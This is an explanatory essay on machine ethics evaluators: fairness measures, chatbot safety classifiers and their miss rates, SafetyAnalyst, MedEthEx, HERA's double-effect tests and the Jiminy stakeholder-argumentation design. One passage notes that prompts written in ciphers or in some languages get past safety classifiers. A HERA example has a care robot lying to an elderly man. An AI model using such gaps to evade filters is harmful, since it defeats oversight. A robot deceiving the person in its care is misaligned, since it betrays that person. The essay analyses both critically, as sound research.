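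One reply is that some of the measures matter more than others. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration, a measure related to equal predictive value. A tool is calibrated if, for example, 15% of the people in each group who are given a 15% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports the philosopher Lily Hu's objection that a tool calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate.

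In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration is the wrong kind of measure, because it concerns what to believe about people, while fairness concerns how to treat them. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can indicate how a decision-maker trades one kind of error against the other. She treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. The hospital program passes her test because it makes 100 errors of each kind in group A and 40 of each kind in group B, so the ratio is one to one in both, despite the fourfold gap in false positive rates.

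A more practical way to choose is to consider what the rating is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that more false positives for Black inmates seem unfair if a high-risk rating keeps people in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services. In the hospital, a flag gets a patient a bed, so the serious error is missing someone who needs one. The program misses 20% of such patients in each group, so it treats the groups equally on the measure that matters most here. Its false positives are unequal, so more patients in group A get beds they don't need, which is a problem mainly because beds are scarce.

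A fairness evaluator with the right measure can still approve a bad change. Raghavan cites research on fairness measures that are compatible with each other. It found that satisfying them in practice meant making predictions worse for one group without improving outcomes for anyone else. If the program started missing more patients in one group to match its miss rate in the other, the fairness evaluator would correctly register an improvement, while the harm evaluator would correctly register more untreated patients.

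Another reply is to keep the score but change how people use it. A court could offer support instead of detention after a high-risk rating. The hospital could use its flags to decide where to send extra nurses as well as who gets the bed. The mathematics still applies when the score predicts who needs help, but Raghavan notes that people may object less to unequal errors when the intervention is meant to help.

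Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, wants to widen the question further, to what he calls substantive fairness. He argues that reformers should ask what injustices lie behind the numbers and how to remedy them. Perhaps group A's patients deteriorate more often because they had worse care before they arrived. This reply addresses the cause of the conflict, but an evaluator that checks bed allocations can do very little with it, because the options it receives won't include opening a clinic in another part of town.

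### Classifiers trained on a policy

Chatbots rarely have figures like a 0.1% chance of death to work with. When a user asks how a scam works, the evaluator must judge from the text alone whether answering is safe.

The most common evaluator of this kind is a classifier. Developers write a policy that lists the kinds of content they want to block, collect examples with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and train a language model to predict the label. The classifier is fast, but the policy is implicit in the model, so changing the policy usually means retraining the model.

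In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) compared several such classifiers with GPT-4, a general-purpose model given only instructions to judge prompts, and with their own system, which lists harms and benefits. They reported F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms in one number. The two largest test sets, AIR-Bench and SORRY-Bench, contain only unsafe prompts, so false alarms cannot occur and the miss rate is 1 − F1/(2 − F1).

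| Evaluator | Method | Missed on AIR-Bench | Missed on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Trained classifier | 48% | 58% |
| WildGuard | Trained classifier | 22% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | General model with instructions | 27% | 36% |
| SafetyAnalyst | Weighted harms and benefits | 20% | 39% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may miss fewer unsafe prompts. The figures also don't measure false alarms, so an evaluator that blocked every prompt would have a perfect record on both sets. The same caution applies to the paper's headline result, an average F1 of 81.2 for SafetyAnalyst against 71.7 for WildGuard, because these two sets supply almost 90% of the prompts in the average. WildGuard scored higher on all four of the smaller test sets, including the only two that contain both safe and unsafe prompts.

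Many of the misses had little to do with ethics, because the evaluator couldn't read the request and so couldn't apply its policy to it. Some SORRY-Bench prompts are in simple ciphers, and only GPT-4o could recognise some of these as unsafe. WildGuard failed on some prompts in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. The governor had a similar limitation, since it couldn't protect a cemetery that was missing from its map.

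Other differences come from the policy itself. Aegis-Guard, another classifier, has a category for prompts that need caution, which one version treats as unsafe and the other as safe. On AIR-Bench, the first version misses 28% of unsafe prompts and the second misses 55%. Differences in error rates between evaluators therefore partly reflect the rules that people gave them.

### Listing harms and benefits

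SafetyAnalyst comes closer to the harm evaluator's formula. It assumes that the chatbot will answer the prompt and works through the consequences in steps. It lists the people and institutions that the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. The harmful actions come from a taxonomy based on government and company policies. Each effect gets three labels:

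- likelihood: low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%)
- severity, or extent in the case of benefits: minor, significant, substantial or major
- timing: immediate or later.

Li and colleagues trained one small language model to list harms and another to list benefits, using 18.5 million items that larger models had generated from about 19,000 prompts. A separate formula multiplies the weights for each effect's action, likelihood, severity and timing, and adds up the products, counting benefits as negative. If the total is above zero, the prompt is classified as unsafe. The researchers fitted the formula's 28 weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

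For the question "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the three largest harms, including money that victims might lose, contribute 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07 to the total. The three largest benefits, including users learning to recognise the scams, contribute −0.13 each. With the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the system narrowly classifies the prompt as safe. A bank could give more weight to financial losses and get the opposite verdict from the same list of effects.

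The main attraction of SafetyAnalyst's design is that an auditor can see exactly which effects decided a case, because the system calculates its verdict only from the listed effects. GPT-4 can also explain a verdict, but the explanation may not be what produced it. SafetyAnalyst is slower than WildGuard, taking 6.12 seconds per prompt against 0.22, though running its two models in parallel would halve its time.

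The fitted weights are less reassuring, because they give almost no weight to minor harms or to effects with a low likelihood, and the same weight to every other level of severity. Li and colleagues put a benefit's importance at 7.59% of a harm's, although the gap is much narrower in the phishing example. When they randomly shuffled the severity labels, the F1 on one test set barely changed, from 88.8 to 89.1, but shuffling the likelihood labels reduced it to 76.6.

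With these weights, SafetyAnalyst mostly counts likely harms of more than minor severity. It could not have helped with options X and Y, because a 10% chance of a loss and a 0.1% chance of a death both fall under "low" and would get a weight close to zero. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the two probabilities would still have the same label. A safety evaluator with a ceiling of 0.01% would need a much finer scale and a language model that could reliably estimate such small risks.

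The lists can also be wrong. The system failed to list the physical harm to babies when it judged a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, and adjusting the weights cannot correct for a harm missing from the list. Li and colleagues also asked 126 people to check samples of the lists. The raters found 76.5% of SafetyAnalyst's affected parties plausible but only 54.4% of its harmful effects. An auditor can follow the reasoning from effects to verdict, but many of the effects may be doubtful.

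### Grading against a rubric

Some criteria are hard to express as training labels or a formula. Developers can instead give a general-purpose model a written rubric and a case, and ask it for a score or a preference. They can then change the policy just by editing the rubric.

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader of this kind to test autonomous systems, including drones for fire rescue and programs that share out electricity. A simulator runs two scenarios and measures the outcomes, such as the cost and reliability of a power supply. GPT-4o receives a description of the task, both sets of measurements and a stakeholder's criterion in plain language, and answers "1" or "2" for the outcome that fits the criterion better. A second program learns from many such answers which outcomes the stakeholder would prefer, and uses this to pick the next scenarios.

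This division of labour avoids one of SafetyAnalyst's weaknesses. The simulator supplies the facts, so GPT-4o only has to apply the criterion, not guess what would happen. To check the grader's reliability, Parashar and colleagues varied the model and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Such a test can show that the answers are stable, but not that they match what the stakeholder would have said, since a grader could misread "reliable supply" the same way every time.

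Graders can also check for unfairness, but they detect different forms of it than the statistical measures do. *Benchmarking LLM Fairness* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, proposes several language-model evaluators that read a system's drafts. In a credit application, for instance, they would flag a mention of a postcode that might stand in for race, or an explanation that is detailed for one applicant and terse for another. Testers can also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. These methods can catch unequal treatment in a single case, before anyone has data on outcomes. But a bank could treat every such pair identically and still have very different false positive rates for two groups if their base rates differ.

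## Turning ethical theories into separate tests

An evaluator can also apply a whole moral theory instead of a single concern such as fairness. Philosophers usually state their theories in prose, so someone has to decide how to describe a case to the machine and how to calculate from that description whether an act is permissible or forbidden. McKinlay and colleagues name implementing ethical theory and expressing priorities as the two main kinds of challenge in aligning AI with human values.

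### A patient who refuses treatment

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) acknowledge that people find their ethical beliefs hard to codify, but consider it essential to try. Their program, MedEthEx, advises health-care workers on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

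The program uses three duties from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: autonomy (respecting the patient's own choice), non-maleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good). All three are prima facie duties, so none is absolute. The program scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The scores might look like this:

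| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +2 | −1 |
| Non-maleficence | −2 | +2 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 |

If the program simply added up the scores, trying again would win by +3 to −2. Yet medical ethicists generally hold that the worker should accept a refusal like this one. The designers could have adjusted the weights by hand until the total came out right. Instead they gave the program cases with the ethicists' answers and used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. It learned this rule:

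*Try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise, accept it.*

The religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker accepts it. If he had refused out of an irrational fear of antibiotics, the autonomy score for accepting his refusal might fall from +2 to +1, and the worker should try again to persuade him.

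The program learned the rule from only four training cases. The designers also reversed the order of the options in each case to produce four examples of wrong answers. Only 18 combinations of scores can arise in this type of dilemma, and the rule gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14 too. This is a modest result, since someone could write all 18 answers in a table. The rule's advantage over a table is that a doctor can read it and dispute it. But the program can't judge whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Somebody has to decide that before entering the scores, and it is often the hardest part of the case.

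MedEthEx remained an early prototype. Meier, Hein and colleagues present a later adviser in *METHAD*. The adviser was developed at the Technical University of Munich and covers a range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

### Two tests on one set of facts

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that applies several ethical principles separately to the same description of a case, whereas MedEthEx combines its duties in one rule. HERA's designers reason that an action acceptable under several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can pause and ask a human when the principles conflict.

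The description is a causal model. It lists the possible actions and their consequences, with an equation for what brings about each consequence. It also gives each action and consequence a utility (a number for how good or bad it is) and records what the agent intends.

The utilitarian test compares totals. If U(w) is the sum of the utilities of everything that happens or is avoided under option w, then:

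w is permissible if and only if U(w) ≥ U(v) for every available option v

The principle of double effect also considers how the agent brings the good result about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes allows a person to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. HERA permits an action under this principle if it meets five conditions:

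1. The action itself is morally good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences that the action causes have a total utility above zero.

Suppose a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version of the case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path, which will kill him. Lindner and colleagues' 2017 paper models the first version, and a modeller can write the second in the same notation by changing one equation:

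| | Diverting | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| The one dies if | the bystander diverts the vehicle | the bystander pushes him |
| The five die if | the bystander does not divert it | the one does not die |

The death of the one person has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the five have a utility of −5 and their survival +5. In both versions, acting gives −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian test therefore permits diverting and pushing, and forbids doing nothing.

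If the bystander intends only to save the five and neither action is bad in itself, both versions meet every condition of double effect except possibly the fourth. HERA checks that condition by changing one fact in the model while keeping the action the same. If the person on the side track survives, the five are still safe because the vehicle is no longer heading for them, so his death is a side effect and diverting is permissible. In the pushing model, the five die if the man survives, so his death is the means of saving them and pushing is forbidden.

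Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, and got the same split. Their version had two people on the main track instead of five. Pushing met every condition they checked except the one about means.

### How the model affects the verdict

The result for pushing depends on whether the model separates the man's death from his body's presence on the track, a choice that is easy to miss. His body stops the vehicle, not his death. Suppose the modeller uses one variable for "his body is on the track" and another for "he dies", and makes the rescue depend only on the first. The five are then saved even if he survives the impact, so his death is a side effect and HERA's fourth condition permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia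 lists it among the criticisms of double effect.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition of a means avoids this problem. Their program removes every statement that mentions the person harmed, then checks whether the good result still follows. Without the man there is no body on the track, so pushing him fails the test however the modeller divides up the variables. They concede that the definition becomes unintuitive when the two events involve the same object, such as hitting a window and the window breaking.

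*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models both versions of the runaway vehicle problem, giving the act of pushing a utility of −1 and the act of diverting a utility of 0. Pushing therefore fails the first condition of double effect, regardless of whether harm is used as a means. Many people would agree that pushing is wrong in itself, but here that judgement is an input from the modeller rather than a result the program derives.

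The verdict looks worse in a case from the 2017 paper. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard, and the crew can save three by throwing the biggest man into the sea. HERA's double-effect test permits this. He would drown anyway if the boat sank, so under HERA's definition of a cause, throwing him overboard does not cause his death. By the same reasoning, if two gunmen shot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither gunman would have caused the death. The designers mention that more elaborate definitions of causation exist, but they leave them out.

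Double effect can also be the stricter test. In another of their cases, a care robot lies to an elderly man, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He exercises, and his health improves. The utilitarian test permits the lie because his good health outweighs his false belief, but double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means to the good health.

The 2019 paper extends such tests from single actions to whole plans. A utilitarian evaluator that judged each step separately would block any step that temporarily made things worse, even if the best result depended on it. Lindner and colleagues therefore judge a plan by its final state. This misses harm that occurs during the plan but has disappeared by the end, unless the modeller carries it forward. They also tested a principle based on Asimov's first law, which forbids both causing harm and failing to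 prevent it. It ruled out every option, including doing nothing, in both versions of the runaway vehicle case.

### What each test needs to know

A test for double effect has to consider the agent's intentions, which a utilitarian test can ignore. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Their actions and results are the same, but only the car without that desire complies with double effect.

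So an evaluator that uses this principle needs access to the proposer's intentions, which a planning program with an explicit goal can supply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify a system that reveals only its actions, and an evaluator that asks such a system what it intends has to trust the answer. They also leave out one of their own conditions, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it would require the program to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

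The tests can also give different results from the same evidence. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either bake a cake or kill three people and does not know whether people value cakes or deaths. It starts with a 50% belief that baking is permissible under double effect, and the same under utilitarianism. After it sees someone praise a cake, its belief rises to 80% under double effect but stays at 50% under utilitarianism, because it still can't rule out that killing is better. The utilitarian figure rises to 80% only after the robot also sees someone condemn a death.

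### Why virtue ethics is rarely a test

A programmer can write "maximise the total" or "no harm as a means" as a formula, but virtue ethics has no obvious equivalent. In a common version, the right action is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. This helps an engineer only if the machine can already predict what such a person would do. Rules for individual virtues don't solve the problem, since jumping into a river may be brave for a strong swimmer but reckless for a weak one.

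The main difficulty in turning an ethical theory into a test is probably deciding what to formalise, rather than finding a logic that can express it. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that researchers have modelled virtue ethics in the same logic as double effect.

As a substitute, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained a language model on crowdworker-labelled sentences from an existing dataset called ETHICS. For virtue ethics, they compiled 695 words for character traits and scored each by how positive or negative it is. Given a description of an action, their evaluator finds the trait that fits best and returns its score. This differs greatly from the theory. If a burglar keeps his nerve while robbing a house, the best match could be "courageous", and the evaluator would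 then approve.

Their utilitarian evaluator has a similar problem. The crowdworkers rated the well-being of only the person in the sentence, not everyone affected. Someone who lies on a job application and gets the job of her dreams could score very well, because the rating excludes the candidate who lost out. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset does not fully match the theories, and say they used it because no other dataset based on ethical theories existed.

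### Theories as checklists

Developers who use current language models can skip the training and turn each theory into a list of questions. For the hospital bed, a utilitarian checklist might ask who is affected and how much each person stands to gain or lose. A Kantian one might ask whether the hospital could want every hospital to follow the same policy, and whether it uses any patient merely as a means. A virtue checklist might ask what the choice would show about the hospital's compassion and fairness. The model answers each question, and the answers together determine the verdict. Some benchmarks work similarly. In MoReBench, for instance, experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for scoring a model's reasoning, and one part of the test has models reason within five named theories. Giving the model a persona such as "Kantian" requires even less writing, because the model supplies the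 theory itself.

A checklist is much easier to write than a causal model, and the evaluator can read an ordinary description of the case. But a checklist leaves out parts of the theories. HERA's utilitarian test compares each option with all the others, so an option with large benefits still fails if a better one exists. A checklist that considers one proposal at a time could approve the same option because its consequences are good. The answer to the Kantian question about a shared policy depends on how the model words the policy. "Give the bed to whoever benefits most" and "give the bed to whoever benefits most, even if that is never an elderly patient" could describe the same decision and get different answers. Adding up the answers also lets a strong "yes" on one question outweigh a "no" on another, although a Kantian would reject any option that uses someone merely as a means.

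Like the formal tests, a checklist can be used to assess only the options supplied. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and an option that reframed the problem to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. People chose one of the two additions about 60% of the time. Utilitarian and Kantian evaluators that assess only the original two options may therefore both miss the answer that most people would prefer.

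If a language model also writes the extra options, its judgement of them needs checking. People in the experiment chose the extra options about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 language models that Choi and colleagues tested chose them 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison can't prove that authorship caused the gap, but it is a reason to test an evaluator on options from both sources.

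### Can morality be codified?

Some philosophers would say these problems have no technical fix. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that a mature moral outlook can't be reduced to a set of rules. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes give an answer that seems wrong even to the person who wrote them. On his view, a virtuous person sees what a situation requires rather than deducing it from principles.

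Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that principles misrepresent reasons, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it may be no reason at all if you find out that she stole it from a library. In MedEthEx, by contrast, a benefit to the patient always counts in favour of pressing him to accept treatment. HERA can avoid this assumption because the modeller sets the utilities afresh for each case, but then the modeller makes the moral judgements that Dancy says no rule can make.

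One reply is that a rule can include its exceptions, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". Dancy's example shows that rules need conditions, but it doesn't show that the list of conditions is endless. The list might be short in a limited domain. For example, a hospital's test for allocating beds doesn't need to be a complete theory of morality.

MedEthEx gives this reply some support, because one short rule matched the ethicists in every combination of scores. But somebody still has to notice when a case falls outside the program's domain. Suppose the patient who refuses the antibiotic has an infection that could spread through the ward. None of the three duties covers the other patients, so the program would still advise the worker to accept the refusal. Larry Churchill (2026) similarly argues in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* that a machine could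 be excellent at ethical reasoning and still fail to recognise an ethical issue. He thinks that people learn to recognise ethical issues through emotion, imagination and habit as well as reasoning.

The evidence on double effect is mixed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a study by Hauser and colleagues in which many people with different backgrounds and ethical views made choices that followed the principle. This suggests that at least some moral judgement follows a pattern that people can write down. But the same study included a case where people accepted an action that double effect forbids because it uses harm as a means. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect" for such cases, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not strictly intend it. Someone who believes in codification can call Kamm's doctrine progress towards a better rule. McDowell would expect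 another exception, and HERA's verdict on the boat looks like one.

His objection has less force against an evaluator that learns from cases or is a general language model, because nobody has to write a complete code for it. Such an evaluator may judge the stolen library book correctly without any rule about stolen books. But an auditor cannot find its mistakes by reading its rules, as a doctor could with MedEthEx, and has to test it case by case.

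## Representing stakeholders and settling their conflicts by argument

MedEthEx learned its rule from medical ethicists, and HERA gets its utilities from whoever writes the model. Neither lets the patient, the hospital's lawyers or the manufacturer add their own rules. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component that gives each stakeholder an evaluator, called an avatar. The component is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. Stakeholders supply their norms in advance because they can't be available every time a machine has to make a decision.

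Stakeholders don't need to share a moral theory, or even have one. Their norms come in three kinds. Regulative norms impose obligations, such as keeping a client's confidences. Permissive norms make exceptions, such as allowing a breach of confidence when the client is dangerous. Constitutive norms classify things, such as treating a signed document with stated terms as a contract.

Jiminy settles conflicts between norms by argument rather than by vote. Alcaraz (2026) explains in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that if stakeholders judge a case separately, one who has a very relevant argument can't present it to the others, who might have changed their minds.

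### Accepting and rejecting arguments

Jiminy uses abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (Args, R), where Args is a set of arguments and the attack relation R ⊆ Args × Args lists which arguments attack which. The framework is abstract because it leaves out the content of the arguments.

A cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to find the grounded set:

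1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has only rejected attackers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Dung's definition gives the same result. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member, and it defends an argument if its members attack all of that argument's attackers. A complete set is conflict-free, defends all its members and contains everything it defends. The grounded set is the smallest complete set, and every framework has exactly one.

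Suppose argument a attacks argument b, and b attacks argument c. In the hospital, c might be "Give the bed to Mr Olsen, who would benefit most", b might be "Mr Olsen went home this morning", and a might be "That record belongs to a different Mr Olsen". Nothing attacks a, so the program accepts it and rejects b. It then accepts c, because c's only attacker has been rejected, and the grounded set is {a, c}. Repeating an argument gives it no extra weight. If Mr Olsen really has gone home, the argument for giving him the bed fails even if ten stakeholders make it.

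Now suppose a and b attack each other. For example, a is "Give the bed to whoever benefits most" and b is "Hold a lottery, because the patients have equal claims". The procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, so it accepts neither. Jiminy can instead look for preferred sets, which are complete sets that are as large as possible. Here they are {a} and {b}. Each is a coherent position, but the sets alone don't determine which to choose.

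### Four levels

Jiminy first checks whether any norm applies to the situation. If none does, the machine carries on with its ordinary program. Otherwise Jiminy looks for a dilemma, which exists if the accepted sets contain conflicting obligations. It can do this at four levels:

1. **Separate stakeholders.** Jiminy works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend and compares the results. If there is smoke in a hospital and everyone's norms recommend sounding the fire alarm, there is nothing to resolve.
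2. **Combined arguments.** It puts everyone's arguments into one framework, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. **Combined norms.** It pools the norms themselves, so that a new argument can join one stakeholder's classification to another's obligation.
4. **Priorities.** It applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which context.

Jiminy can stop at the first level that has no dilemma. Liao and colleagues suggest stopping there for sensitive applications, because it avoids favouring one stakeholder unless necessary. Each further level can increase the number of candidate sets exponentially, so a self-driving car might work through only as many levels as its deadline allows.

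An attack succeeds only if the attacking argument has enough priority. Observed facts outrank classifications, which outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations. This ranking prevents wishful thinking. For example, a company's duty to register can't establish that it has registered.

### A speaker that overhears a threat

In the paper's main example, a smart speaker collects data from its users and picks up signs of a critical danger to society. Its manufacturer is a registered company in Norway. The stakeholders' norms produce these arguments:

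| Conclusion | Whose norm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the law | Law | The manufacturer made the device |
| Protect privacy | User | The device collects user data |
| Report the threat | User | The data indicate a danger |
| Collect data without permission | Manufacturer | The data indicate a danger |
| The company does business in Norway | Manufacturer | It is a registered company there |

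The model also lists which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. Collecting data without permission also attacks complying with the law, and protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, but these two attacks go only one way.

At the first level, the user's argument for privacy defeats the user's own argument for reporting. The three stakeholders' norms then lead to recommendations to protect privacy, comply with the law and collect data without permission, each of which conflicts with the other two.

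Combining the arguments leaves two preferred sets. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat, and in the other it protects privacy. The grounded set contains no obligations. Liao and colleagues use preferred sets in the example because grounded sets easily lead to empty recommendations.

Pooling the norms creates a new argument. According to the manufacturer's norm, a registered company in Norway is doing business there, and according to a legal norm, such a business must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The new argument conflicts with collecting data without permission, and there are now three preferred sets instead of two:

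- comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR
- collect data without permission and report the threat
- protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

So this step makes the dilemma worse. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. Pooling the norms then resolves the dilemma, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

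In the original example, Jiminy needs its priority rules. If a device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. If there is a critical danger, the law takes priority over the user; otherwise, the user takes priority over the law. Here the device collects data and there is a critical danger, so nothing can defeat the argument for complying with the law. That argument defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data without permission. With the privacy argument defeated, nothing defeats the argument for reporting the threat. Jiminy recommends complying with the law, reporting the threat and complying with the GDPR.

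The explanation traces the same steps in reverse. The speaker should report because the data indicate a danger and one of the user's norms requires a report. The argument for complying with the law defeats the only opposing argument, which is about privacy, because the law has priority over the user when there is a danger. A householder who objects can see from the explanation which norm or priority to challenge, but not why the law has priority.

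She might also ask why the speaker should comply with the GDPR but not protect her privacy. This is because the list of conflicts treats complying with the law as incompatible with protecting privacy, even though the GDPR is itself a privacy law. All the stakeholders share this list, and a doubtful entry can change the recommendation no matter how carefully they write their norms.

### Who is entitled to supply norms?

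Liao and colleagues think the people and institutions affected by a machine's moral behaviour should have a say in it, including people who merely share a space with the machine. But their example has only three stakeholders. A dinner guest whose voice the speaker records has no avatar, and neither do the people in danger. These omissions don't show up in the argumentation, because missing stakeholders contribute no arguments. The law's avatar also depends on an engineer, who has to turn legal texts into norms.

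Somebody must also decide whose view takes priority. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the design, describes a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The parents' and manufacturer's norms oppose calling the police, but the legal norms require it. The argumentation leaves two preferred sets of arguments, one for calling and one against. The program then compares the values behind the two sets, using a ranking it has been given, with legality at the top and health at the bottom.

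The result depends on how it compares the two sets of values. One method checks whether every value on one side has a counterpart on the other that is at least as important. This favours calling the police, because nothing on the other side matches legality. Another method compares only the least important value on each side, which is health in both cases, so the two sets tie. The family may never have seen the ranking or the comparison method that determines whether the home reports a child to the police.

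The 2023 version uses priorities that depend on context rather than a general ranking, because people may not agree on one. But it takes these priorities as given and describes their source only as "domain specific". Whoever writes them has more power than any stakeholder, since the priorities decide the dilemmas that argument can't settle. Liao and colleagues describe the stakeholder who gets priority as the most competent or the one with the most relevant expertise, but a security company may know a lot about threats without being entitled to decide what a family's speaker records. The example's rules also let the user outrank the law whenever there is no danger, and it is hard to see why they should.

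A stakeholder could use a permission to get around the priorities. Under the current definitions, a permission outranks an obligation no matter which stakeholder supplied it, and the priority rules only reorder arguments of the same kind. For example, the manufacturer could supply a norm that permits it to leave users' privacy unprotected, which would defeat the user's privacy argument even if the user had priority over the manufacturer. A designer could prevent this by restricting who may grant which permissions.

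Liao and colleagues rely partly on openness, because stakeholders can inspect and criticise each other's norms. Alcaraz objects that openness may discourage stakeholders from supplying norms at all. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, and others can use what it discloses against it. In the speaker example, the manufacturer's norm about doing business in Norway, which a cautious lawyer would have left out, supplies half of the GDPR argument against collecting data without permission.

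### When the facts are in dispute

Avatars can disagree about how to classify a situation. Liao and colleagues give the example of a speaker that overhears possible blasphemy. One stakeholder might argue that the conversation doesn't count as blasphemy, and another that the voices belong to children. To prevent self-serving classifications, a stakeholder that would gain priority in a life-threatening situation must first successfully defend its claim that the situation is life-threatening against the other stakeholders' objections.

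The avatars can't dispute an observation in the same way, because they all work from one shared set of observed facts. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that what legally constitutes a threat is open to debate, but they treat the danger as an observed fact to keep the example short. If the speaker actually overheard a television thriller, no avatar can challenge the mistake. Treating the danger as a classification would help only if someone had supplied a norm about television.

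Alcaraz adds that Jiminy has no way to handle uncertainty. A detector that estimates a 70% chance of a threat would have to report either a threat or no threat, and whether the user or the law took priority would depend on that report.

If no stakeholder anticipated a situation and none of the norms apply, Jiminy classes it as not morally sensitive and leaves the machine to its ordinary program. Liao and colleagues accept this limit and point out that legislators can't foresee every danger either. Jiminy can also fail to resolve a dilemma even with its priority rules. One option Liao and colleagues suggest is to let the machine choose freely, which might be acceptable for a speaker but not for a weapon.

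### Tests and later versions

*The Jiminy Advisor* supports its design with proofs and worked examples, not trials. In a short summary of the paper, Liao and colleagues write that it is still difficult to evaluate the shortcomings of any such method, apart from the engineering challenges. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) says that most current agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, operate without explicit normative constraints.

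Alcaraz tested an adaptation of Jiminy in simulation for a doctoral thesis supervised by Leendert van der Torre, one of Jiminy's designers. He used the avatars to train a taxi by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the avatars argue about whether a norm applies in the taxi's new situation. If the norm applies and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a violation signal.

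Suppose the taxi stops on a city street to pick up a customer, although a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the norm, and the police's argument that there is parking nearby attacks the company's argument. As in the case of Mr Olsen, the norm therefore applies, and the taxi has broken it. Alcaraz recommends the grounded set because it is unique and relatively quick to compute. If a norm remains undecided, the program consults a ranking of the stakeholders, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it treats the norm as not applying, which favours the taxi.

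Once trained, the taxi doesn't need the avatars, so the stakeholders' norms can stay private. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident. But the taxi can't follow a new norm without further training, so it lacks one of Jiminy's main advantages. Liao and colleagues wanted people to be able to add and remove stakeholders during a machine's lifetime.

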